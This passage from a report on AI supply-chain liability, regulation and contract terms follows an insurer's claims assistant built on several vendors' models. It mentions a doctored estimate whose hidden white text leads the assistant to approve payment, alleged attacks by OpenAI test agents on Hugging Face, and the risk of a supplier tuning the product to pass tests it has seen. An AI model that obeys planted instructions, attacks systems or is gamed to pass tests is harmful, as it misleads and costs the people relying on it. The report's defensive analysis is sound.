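Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, but the final law uses fixed dates. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches its health pricing tool in 2027 could avoid the new duties for some time, but later replacing the underlying model, perhaps because the old one had become unavailable, might count as such a change. The vendor would then have to comply while also adapting to the new model.

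The ban on intimate images covers systems designed to make them. It also covers faults like Grok's, where a system can foreseeably make such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The system's provider is responsible for complying, so a vendor that builds an image editor on another company's model needs adequate safeguards in the finished product, even if the model's developer has neglected its own. A business that uses the editor breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited images.

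The software company must currently make sure policyholders know that the claims assistant is an AI. It must also mark the assistant's text as AI-generated in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. Neither duty would stop the assistant from paying a claim based on a doctored estimate.

### Who supervises a product built on another company's model

The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Since July it has also been the only supervisor of an AI system's provider if that provider, or another in the same undertaking, developed the underlying model. It has the same role for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describe the same-provider rule as covering a group of companies, but the adopted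 wording is "the same undertaking". In EU competition law, that term usually means companies under common control. If the AI Office reads the term that way, a minority investment such as Amazon's in Anthropic would not put the two companies in the same undertaking.

Applied to particular products, the wording suggests the following:

| Product | Maker of the system | Maker of the model | Supervisor of the system's provider |
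|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Google | Google | AI Office |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, when it runs on Claude | Microsoft | Anthropic | National authorities |
| The claims assistant | The software company | OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek | National authorities |

The AI Office's exclusive power has exceptions, including products under certain EU safety laws, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and systems that financial institutions provide. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities supervise these. The law also doesn't specify who supervises a product that combines its maker's own model with another company's. If Copilot used a Microsoft model to draft a report and Claude to review it, the AI Office and a national authority might both have a case for supervising it.

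The division affects how easily a regulator could investigate the doctored estimate. The German authority could examine how the assistant handles uploads and approves payments, but only the Commission can enforce OpenAI's duties as a model provider. The German authority could ask the Commission to use those powers where necessary and proportionate. If the same fault appeared in Gemini in Workspace, one regulator could trace it from the model's training to the finished product.

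National supervision can help because a local authority may know more about insurance than the AI Office does. For high-risk systems used directly in financial services, the supervisor is normally the authority that already oversees the financial firm. The insurer also remains under national supervision when it uses Google's product, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. A vendor that combines several developers' models should keep records that let a regulator tell whether a fault is in the product or in one of the models, because it is possible that no single authority can obtain all the evidence.

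### California and New York

The two American state laws apply much further up the supply chain. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

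New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws face political opposition. A presidential order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order doesn't repeal those laws by itself.

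Neither law imposes duties on Amazon merely for reselling Claude, or on the software company merely for building a product on it. The laws can still help a vendor because the reports are public, whereas the EU Act allows a developer to limit its documentation to companies that build on the model. But the laws focus on disasters. California defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer's published framework may therefore cover biological weapons in detail without mentioning insurance fraud.

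### Banks and insurers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, with exemptions for some small ones. A firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations under DORA and financial services law. If OpenAI's model caused the assistant to fail in a way that broke those rules, the German insurer would still be responsible to its supervisor.

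DORA also requires the insurer's contracts to give it some control over its suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, and paying claims may well be one, the contract must let the insurer inspect and audit the supplier, and the insurer must have a plan for leaving that supplier. The insurer must also keep a register of its technology contracts and consider the risks of long subcontracting chains and of relying on too few suppliers. These duties give the insurer a legal reason to ask the software company which models it uses and who runs them.

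EU authorities can also directly oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial system. The first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This oversight concerns the resilience of technology services and doesn't replace tests of how a model behaves.

In June 2023, the three main federal bank regulators in the United States similarly said in guidance that using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and comply with the law. They expect banks to check suppliers of more critical services more thoroughly, including the suppliers' own subcontractors. The guidance isn't a binding rule, and it doesn't cover insurers, which the states regulate.

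For an enterprise customer such as the insurer, DORA is more useful than the AI Act's documentation duties in one respect, because it requires the insurer to secure audit rights from its direct supplier for important services, while the AI Act gives the insurer no right to a developer's documentation. But that supplier, the software company, can't pass on access it never obtained from Amazon or OpenAI.

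### Who must report an incident

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | National authority, or the AI Office if it supervises the system | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
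| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| California's SB 53 | The frontier developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The large frontier developer | A state office | 72 hours |
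| DORA | The financial firm | Its financial supervisor | Within 4 hours of classing an incident as major and 24 hours of learning of it |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems will have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A few wrongful payments would probably not qualify. The AI Office also expects developers of models with systemic risk to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

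Most of these reports go to a regulator, and developers don't have to send any of them to the companies that use their models. The closest thing to a duty to warn those companies is the requirement that developers keep a model's documentation up to date, which should mean adding newly discovered limitations. DORA gives the insurer more protection, because the insurer's contracts for critical or important functions must require suppliers to report developments that could materially affect the service. The software company can report only what it knows, so it needs a similar promise from Amazon and from each developer.

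## Who pays when a product built on several models causes harm

Regulators' fines go to the state, so anyone harmed by a product has to claim compensation separately. Supplier contracts such as Anthropic's limit what one company can recover from another, but they can't limit what a company owes an injured person under EU product liability law. That law will soon cover cloud software like the claims assistant.

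### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. According to a summary by the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new. If the software company replaced a model in 2027 and this increased the risk in a way its original assessment hadn't foreseen, the assistant could come under the new rules.

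A manufacturer is liable for harm its product causes if the product isn't as safe as the public may expect or the law requires, even if the manufacturer was careful. A warning label doesn't make an unsafe product safe. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud.

| Company | Likely position | When it would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The software company | Manufacturer of the assistant | When a defect in the assistant causes the harm, including a defect in a model it built in |
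| OpenAI or Anthropic | Manufacturer of a component | When its model was defective and made the assistant defective |
| The insurer | User of the assistant | As a manufacturer, if it puts its own name on the assistant or develops one for its own use |
| Amazon | Unclear, because it runs the models but didn't train them | Possibly as supplier of a component; a mere distributor is liable only if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month |

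The second row depends on interpretation. The Directive names providers of AI systems as manufacturers and doesn't mention models. But it defines a component as any item, tangible or not, that forms part of a product or connects to it, which seems broad enough to include a model.

A developer might also argue that bad advice is only information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. The Directive's examples of such information are media files, e-books and source code. But an answer that software generates for one person seems closer to the software's behaviour than to the contents of an e-book, and the Directive holds manufacturers responsible for unexpected behaviour that their designs allow. The injured person appears to have the better argument, though courts will have to settle the question.

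DeepSeek may have a stronger defence because the Directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity. If DeepSeek's published weights qualify, the software company, not DeepSeek, is liable for defects in the model.

The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

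- the company doesn't disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which can include a rule on keeping logs
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. They don't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

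If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover full compensation from any one of them. That company can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. The companies owe the same amount even if an outsider, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness, helped cause the damage.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

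The insurer therefore can't use the Directive to recover money its assistant paid out on doctored estimates, and the software company can't use it to recover sales it lost when a developer withdrew a model. Both depend mainly on their supplier contracts, including the disclaimers and liability caps in them.

A policyholder who loses only money has to rely on other law too. If the assistant wrongly tells her that her policy excludes burst pipes, her claim is against the insurer under the policy or national law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites cases on this point, including a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

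### Negligence, components and agents in the United States

American courts are applying older law to AI, and no federal statute ties that law together. Under negligence law, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the harm. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that this is hard with a large model because the claimant has to prove what the company should have done differently. The company can't escape liability simply by saying that nobody could have predicted the model's exact words, because, as Blycha and colleagues explain, the test is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

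A claimant can also argue that the product was defective, but American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. Hilbert reports that most examine individual design features, while at least one has treated an entire chatbot as a product.

Under the usual American rule, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. A developer that has never heard of the claims assistant would be hard to sue on the second ground, while one that sent engineers to help design it would be easier to sue. This gives developers a reason to avoid getting involved in customers' products.

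A court let claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against both Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot, and Google, which was accused of contributing the underlying technology while knowing the risks. A technology supplier can therefore remain a defendant even if it didn't deploy the product, but the court did not decide whether Google was liable.

The third route treats a vendor as its customer's agent. The leading example is Mobley v. Workday, in which Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's applicant-screening software discriminated against him based on race, age and disability. In 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). According to the law firm Proskauer, the court had earlier rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency. It now accepted that Workday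 could be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to its software their traditional function of rejecting or advancing candidates.

Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the court relied on an earlier decision under which such an agent can itself be liable. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes the judge's statement that employers can't avoid liability by delegating functions like hiring.

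The court in this case has decided only that the claims can proceed, although Hilbert describes the company as having been "held liable". In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse permission for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

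Insurers traditionally decide claims, just as employers traditionally reject applicants, so a policyholder's lawyer might try the argument from the Workday ruling against the software company. But that ruling depends partly on the wording of employment laws, and Hilbert considers it unclear whether agency law applies to a developer further up the supply chain.

California's case against OpenAI is about a developer's duty to the public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. It accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading customers and the public about its controls.

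The case has just begun, and the allegations are unproven. The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and an end to what it calls a public nuisance, so a win wouldn't directly compensate a business that had built on OpenAI's models. The alleged attack also came from OpenAI's own testing, not a customer's product. But a ruling that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading could help a vendor that had relied on them.

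### A hiring system whose parts all comply

Workday's defence shows how a supply chain complicates such claims. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each employer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters make the decisions. Each of these could be true even if the combined process discriminated.

In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (April 2026), Sharma and Molamohammadi examined this problem in AI hiring. They searched three research databases and analysed the EU AI Act, Colorado's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, but didn't test any hiring systems.

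In one example, a program that reads CVs ignores protected characteristics such as race, a ranking model is designed to select groups at equal rates, and the employer sets a cut-off that satisfies the four-fifths rule. Under this American rule of thumb, a hiring process has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Each company can show that it met its own standard of fairness, even if the system as a whole meets none of those standards.

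The same thing can happen when every company uses the same standard. Suppose an applicant must pass three stages, and at each stage the pass rate for one group is 90% of the rate for another. Every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73
```

which doesn't.

Sharma and Molamohammadi also describe a fictional employer whose vendor buys the company that made its matching model. The fairness documents no longer describe the version in use. When a recruiter notices that the system is filtering out certain groups, the vendor blames the employer's cut-offs and the employer blames the vendor's model. The annual audit covered each part separately, as the law required. The vendor refuses a wider audit on grounds of trade secrecy, and the system keeps rejecting the same people even though everyone has complied.

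Like Cobbe and colleagues, the study argues that no company has enough information to assess the whole system. An employer with the right data could still detect discrimination by comparing final selection rates across groups. It is harder to find the cause, and to get it fixed when the employer has the legal duty but the vendor controls the software. The study recommends audits of the complete system and contracts that specify who repairs what, but doesn't test whether these work.

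### A policyholder who follows bad advice

Suppose the software company launches a new version of the claims assistant in 2027. A router sends simple questions to DeepSeek's model and harder ones to Claude. A policyholder in Germany writes that a burst pipe has flooded the room where her fuse box is, and asks whether it's safe to go in and switch off the power. The router passes the question to Claude, which wrongly tells her that it is. She gets an electric shock, and her losses come to €200,000.

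The injured user would probably find it easiest to sue the software company. She must prove that she was injured, that the assistant was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that following its advice caused her injury. She doesn't have to know that there was a router or which model answered. A court could reduce her compensation if she was careless.

To recover compensation from Anthropic, she would have to show that Claude was defective. Anthropic would have a defence if it proved that the defect came from the assistant's design, for example because the software company had configured the assistant to answer emergency questions instead of referring them to a person. She could also sue the insurer as a manufacturer if the assistant carried its name. If the router had chosen DeepSeek's model and the open-source exemption applied, she would have one fewer company to sue, and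 the software company would have nobody to share the cost with under the Directive.

In the United States, the person harmed would probably have to prove negligence, for instance by showing that a careful company would have tested the assistant on household emergencies.

The companies then share the €200,000 largely according to their contracts. Suppose the software company's contract with Anthropic caps what either owes the other at the €40,000 the software company paid Anthropic in the past year, and its contract with the insurer caps the software company's liability at €100,000. The table assumes that the courts enforce both caps and that each company would otherwise owe more than its cap.

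| Who pays the policyholder | What that company recovers | Who finally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The software company | €40,000 from Anthropic | Software company €160,000; Anthropic €40,000 |
| The insurer | €100,000 from the software company, which recovers €40,000 from Anthropic | Insurer €100,000; software company €60,000; Anthropic €40,000 |
| Anthropic | €40,000 from the software company | Anthropic €160,000; software company €40,000 |

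The same accident costs the software company between €40,000 and €160,000, depending on whom the policyholder pursues. Her lawyer will choose the company with the weakest defence or the most money, regardless of which was most at fault.

Indemnities can change these figures. Anthropic's indemnity covers intellectual property, so it doesn't apply to an injury. But the software company's indemnity to Anthropic for breaches of the Usage Policy has no cap. If the assistant had breached that policy, the software company might have to pay the whole €200,000, even though the policyholder had sued only Anthropic.

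A cap may also not protect a company from claims by businesses outside the contract. The insurer has no contract with Anthropic, so after paying the policyholder it could try to recover more than €40,000 from Anthropic directly. The Directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek recourse against a small software maker. It has no similar provision for large developers, so national law determines how far their caps are enforceable.

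### Other ways to divide the loss

One proposal would divide liability according to what each company controlled. Earlier work on agentic AI suggested a similar rule, and Hilbert develops the idea by tracing the human choices behind a system, from its training objective to its supervision after release. A court would ask whether a choice was the company's own, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility it carries. For the electric shock, Anthropic would be responsible for how it trained Claude, and the software company for the router and the missing emergency rule.

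This matches responsibility to the power to prevent harm, but the effect of each choice depends on the others. Either Claude's mistake or the poor system prompt might have been harmless without the other. Hilbert accepts that a court can't calculate the shares as exact probabilities. The policyholder could therefore face a long argument between experts unless she can collect her money first.

A second approach comes from American law on cleaning up toxic waste. Every company that contributed to the harm owes a share, and a company that thinks it owes less must prove it. This takes the burden of proof off the injured person, who has the least information. But it favours companies with good records and large legal teams. Anthropic could produce years of test results, while the software company can't inspect Claude at all and might pay too much because it couldn't prove its case.

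The third option is a common fund. The United States taxes each vaccine dose to compensate people who may have been injured by a vaccine, and requires nuclear operators to pool their insurance. Hilbert reports that about 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. A levy on AI requests could compensate the policyholder without anyone establishing which model or company was to blame.

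A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same, which would weaken the incentive to be careful. A levy based on risk would need comparable safety results from different developers, and these are scarce. Deciding which injuries qualify would also be harder than it is for vaccines, because people use language models for far more purposes. Hilbert proposes such funds in addition to liability for fault, which would preserve some of the incentive.

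The EU's approach already spares the injured person the worst problem with dividing liability by control, because she can collect full compensation from one company and the companies then settle their shares among themselves. The software company's share, however, may depend more on its contracts than on its conduct.

### Insurance

A small software company might be unable to pay €160,000 without insurance. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from general liability policies, so the company can't assume that a policy it bought for ordinary software covers an injury caused by a model's advice. Cover for injuries to other people also wouldn't normally reimburse the insurer in the example for its own overpayments on doctored estimates, which may need a different policy.

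Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether the law should make every company that deploys an AI agent strictly liable for what the agent does. They argue that companies would hesitate to use agents without a practical way to manage and insure that risk. They are promoting a registration system meant to provide one, so they have an interest in the argument. Still, the argument applies to the software company, which faces strict liability for injuries in the EU whether or not it can find an insurer.

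If the policyholder's health insurer pays for her treatment and takes over her rights by law or contract, the Directive also lets the insurer claim compensation from the software company or Anthropic. A company that settles with an injured person may therefore still face a claim from that person's insurer.

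## Writing safety into contracts

Liability rules and insurance determine who pays after an assistant causes harm. A contract can also require work that makes harm less likely, such as testing a new model before it answers policyholders. The insurer's only contract is with the software company, which controls some of that work and depends on Amazon and three developers for the rest.

### Ten terms and who can keep them

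| Term | Failure it addresses | Who can perform it | How the insurer could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of every model used | A DeepSeek model sorts the mail without the insurer's knowledge | The software company | Logs name a model that isn't on the list |
| System cards before launch | The insurer approves a model with a published weakness | Developers write them; the software company passes them on | No card arrives |
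| Version pinning | A new version behaves differently from the one tested | The software company, until the developer retires the version | The version in the logs changes |
| Notice of changes and new suppliers | A change reaches policyholders before anyone tests it | The software company, once it knows of the change | A developer's public notice appears first |
| Test thresholds | The assistant pays too many doctored estimates | The software company, by adjusting the product | The insurer repeats the test |
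| Incident notice | The insurer keeps using a faulty model | Whoever finds the fault, then each company down the chain | Often it couldn't, unless the fault became public |
| Log access | Nobody can tell which model made a mistake | The software company, for its own product | Records of known claims are missing |
| Audit rights | The software company's account of its own work is wrong | The software company, for its own records and staff | It refuses or delays |
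| Right to refuse a model | The product switches to a model the insurer considers unsafe | The software company, if the product works without that model | The refused model appears in the logs |
| Exit help | The insurer can't leave, or its data stays behind | The software company, for the data it holds | A trial export fails; incomplete deletion is hard to detect |

Several of these checks rely on logs, so an insurer that can negotiate only a few terms should make log access one of them. But the logs come from the software company and could be wrong. The insurer can test them by submitting a few claims of its own and comparing the logs with what it sent.

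A company can pin a model version only as long as the developer keeps offering it. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) counts this as 61 days' notice. A software company that had promised an insurer that version for a year would have had to break its promise. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing tools to shut down on the same day, so a company that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a replacement model.

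A software company's promise about something it doesn't control can still be useful. If the company owes the insurer a refund whenever a pinned model version disappears, it has a reason to test a substitute early. But it may raise its price to cover the risk, or sign and hope the version stays available. A promise to forward every retirement notice within a day costs much less, and the insurer can check it against the developer's public announcements.

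The contract should also include remedies for a breach that don't depend on proving a loss, such as the right to switch off automatic payments or end the contract without a fee. If a system card arrives a month late, the insurer has probably lost nothing it could claim in court, and a liability cap may limit what it recovers for a serious loss.

### What vendors disclose about the models underneath

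DataRobot, which sells software for building and running AI applications, lists the models its customers can use in its *AI Policy* (version of 9 October 2026), sorted by developer and sales route. Claude Fable 5 appears once under Anthropic and again under Amazon Bedrock, where AWS's terms apply as well as Anthropic's. Customers must follow each developer's terms as if they had bought the model directly. For each group of models, DataRobot also links to technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data, and safety documentation.

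Some of these links are of little use. Under Claude on Bedrock, the training data link leads to a report on Nova, Amazon's own family of models, and one of the safety links is a Google search for Amazon's risk assessment of Nova Premier. Anthropic's own model reports are listed under the entry for Claude bought directly from Anthropic. For DeepSeek-R1, the training data and safety links lead to the same research paper. The training data entries for Cohere's and Mistral's models on Bedrock are marked "n/a".

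The list is still a good starting point, because a customer can use it to identify which developers to investigate and find gaps in their documentation. It doesn't show which model answered a particular request, which the insurer needs to know after a wrongful payment.

Other vendors disclose less in some respects. Microsoft doesn't always make clear which model a Copilot feature uses, and GitHub didn't name the supplier it blamed for Fable 5's failures in July. An insurer should ask vendors to name the model, version and host behind each function, and to record the same details in the logs.

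### How terms pass along the chain

A flow-down clause requires a company to impose a term on its own customers or suppliers. Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum, which covers the newest Claude and GPT models on its cloud, includes such a clause for companies Google has appointed as resellers or suppliers.

Suppose such a reseller supplies the insurer with Claude Fable. If the insurer is a "Non-TOS Customer", apparently one that hasn't accepted Google's own terms of service, Google Cloud requires the reseller to put two things in the insurer's contract. The first is a set of obligations equivalent to those in the addendum, so the insurer must agree that Google may store its prompts for up to 30 days and let authorised staff read them. The second makes Google a third-party beneficiary, which means it can enforce those terms even though normally only the companies that signed a contract can.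 If the insurer objected to the review, Google could enforce the contract without needing the reseller to act.

The addendum doesn't require the reseller to pass on Google's promises. For example, Google gives 30 days' notice before extending the addendum to an existing feature, but the insurer would get that notice only if its contract with the reseller provided for it. If the software company only builds a product on Google Cloud and Google hasn't appointed it as a reseller or supplier, it may not have to pass on the terms in this way.

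Google can easily pass its terms on to the final customer because it can refuse to supply a reseller that doesn't impose them. Developers' usage policies reach Bedrock customers in a similar way, and ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy* points out that a developer can change its policy without any change to AWS's terms.

The insurer wants its terms to pass the other way, through the software company to Amazon and OpenAI, but it has no comparable leverage over them. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, ran into this problem when it wrote a clause for buying language models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft would have bound the whole supply chain, including developers that might have no part in the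 government's contract. Nvidia objected that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause passes down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

That makes sense for protecting data, but less sense for managing how models behave. If a federal agency used the claims assistant, AWS would be covered because it runs DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek knows how it trained the model, but it would not be covered because it never receives the data.

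The insurer could more realistically ask the software company to forward every safety notice it receives and to use its own contractual rights against suppliers when the insurer requests it. This stops the software company from leaving its existing rights unused, though it gives the insurer no new rights against Amazon.

### The EU and US templates

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (February 2025) are a voluntary working document for public bodies and don't represent the Commission's official position. A lighter version covers AI systems that aren't high-risk. Private companies can borrow from both, and IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes the clauses as an emerging standard for private contracts. The clauses predate the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, so buyers need to check that their references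 to the Act are still current.

GSA's clause has more force. It became mandatory on 19 October 2026 for new GSA contracts within its scope, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's usual purchasing rules that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The details in the table come from the EU text and from Wiley's, Will's and Zava's accounts of the GSA clause.

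| Subject | EU clauses for high-risk systems | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The supplier tests against thresholds set beforehand, in the buyer's environment if asked | The government may run its own automated tests on the live system |
| Replacing a model | New assessment and documents after a substantial modification; no fixed notice period | "Reasonable efforts" to offer the successor alongside the old model for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor versions) |
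| Weaker safeguards | The supplier corrects any breach of the clauses immediately and informs the buyer | Notice within seven days of identifying a material change |
| Logs | The supplier keeps the logs it controls and hands them over at the end; real-time access is optional | A summary of recorded steps, routing decisions, sources and access by human reviewers |
| Checking compliance | An audit once a year or after a substantial modification | Subcontract terms, subcontractors' statements and records of the contractor's own checks |
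| Exit | Handover of data sets and evidence that the supplier destroyed the buyer's data | Permanent deletion, including of retrained weights, with written confirmation |

The EU clauses are stronger on audits. The buyer can interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. A supplier that doesn't fix a defect by the deadline is automatically in default. The buyer normally pays for the audit, including a reasonable fee to the supplier, but doesn't owe the supplier that fee if the audit finds that it broke its obligations. The supplier must also document how it used other companies' pre-trained systems and on what contractual terms.

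The EU template's weakness is how much it leaves to the buyer. It requires test thresholds but gives no numbers, and the annexes for accuracy and robustness are blank. Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticises the accompanying commentary for saying little about how to apply the clauses. An insurer that copied them without filling in the annexes would have a contract that requires testing without an agreed standard. The template can also be excessive for simple products. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* suggests that even the light version may be "overkill" in many cases, such as marketing text that staff review.

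For the insurer, the most useful part of GSA's clause is the right to test the live system as the supplier has configured it, with its models, filters, system prompts and router. The government may also stop using a model at any time, without having to prove that the model failed to meet an agreed threshold.

Its notice rules are weaker than they look. The seven days start when the contractor identifies a harmful change, which may be after the change has gone live. If another company retires the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice and need only use "best efforts" to provide the successor. The log summary covers only what the system records, and GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

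A buyer can also use a contract to weaken safeguards. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reports that a draft contract clause issued in March by the General Services Administration (GSA) would have barred AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Developers' usage policies often go further than the law, so this ban could have overridden some of their refusals. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA removed it in June. A private customer annoyed by mistaken refusals might ask for a similar term, but would do better to ask for a way to report them.

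The final clause still lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. A supplier can't design a test for an undefined term, and it would have the same problem if an insurer demanded a "safe" model.

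### Who can negotiate

Even the federal government had to compromise on its AI contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft. The final clause binds fewer suppliers and, after a termination for cause, caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system at 25% of the value of the affected order.

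The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors only use or integrate other companies' models and can't force developers to change their standard terms or disclose more. The group wanted contractors not to be liable for breaches that result from a developer's refusal to cooperate.

The coalition represents companies that would benefit from this exemption, but the problem is real, and the claims assistant's vendor faces it too. A full exemption would go too far because it would give the vendor less reason to choose cooperative developers. A fairer rule would excuse the vendor only if it had asked for the information, told the insurer about the refusal before signing and offered an alternative model where one existed.

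Large private customers can sometimes change a developer's terms. More than 100 of them helped Anthropic design the arrangement that lets customers store Claude's monitoring logs themselves. Small companies can use this arrangement without negotiating it. But it concerns who stores and reads the logs, so it is not evidence that customers could get Anthropic to guarantee how Claude behaves.

A small customer usually has to accept a developer's or platform's standard terms, but it can choose between sales routes and has more influence over a product vendor that wants its business. If DORA requires audit rights in the German insurer's contract, the insurer can also truthfully tell the software company that it can't sign without them. It should negotiate before the pilot ends, while it can still switch vendors easily.

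### Three draft clauses

These drafts are for the insurer's contract with the software company. The numbers are only examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording to the governing law.

**Models and changes**

> The Supplier shall list every model the Service uses, with its developer, exact version, host and function, and every approved substitute. The Supplier shall give the Customer 30 days' notice of any change to the list and access to a test copy of the changed Service. If a third party makes this impossible, the Supplier shall notify the Customer within one business day and shall not let the new model approve payments until the Customer agrees.

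This clause would not have covered Anthropic's change to Claude Fable 5 in July, when the model stayed the same but a new classifier blocked more requests. The insurer could add filters and system prompts to the list, but the software company can report changes to a supplier's filters only if it learns about them. The software company could also list dozens of approved substitutes and switch between them without notice, so the insurer should limit their number and test each one.

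The notice period could even delay a safety fix. If OpenAI released a version that ignored white text in estimates, the software company would have to keep running the vulnerable version for 30 days unless the insurer agreed to an earlier switch.

**Test threshold**

> Before launch, and before any new model or version goes live, the Customer may submit 1,000 altered estimates of its own choosing to the Service as configured for live use. The Service fails if it approves more than two wrongful payments. After a failure, the Supplier shall require human approval for every payment until the Service passes a new test.

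The insurer chooses the estimates so that the software company can't adjust the assistant to pass a test it has already seen. The software company can read the estimates from earlier tests in its own logs, so the insurer needs to keep writing new ones.

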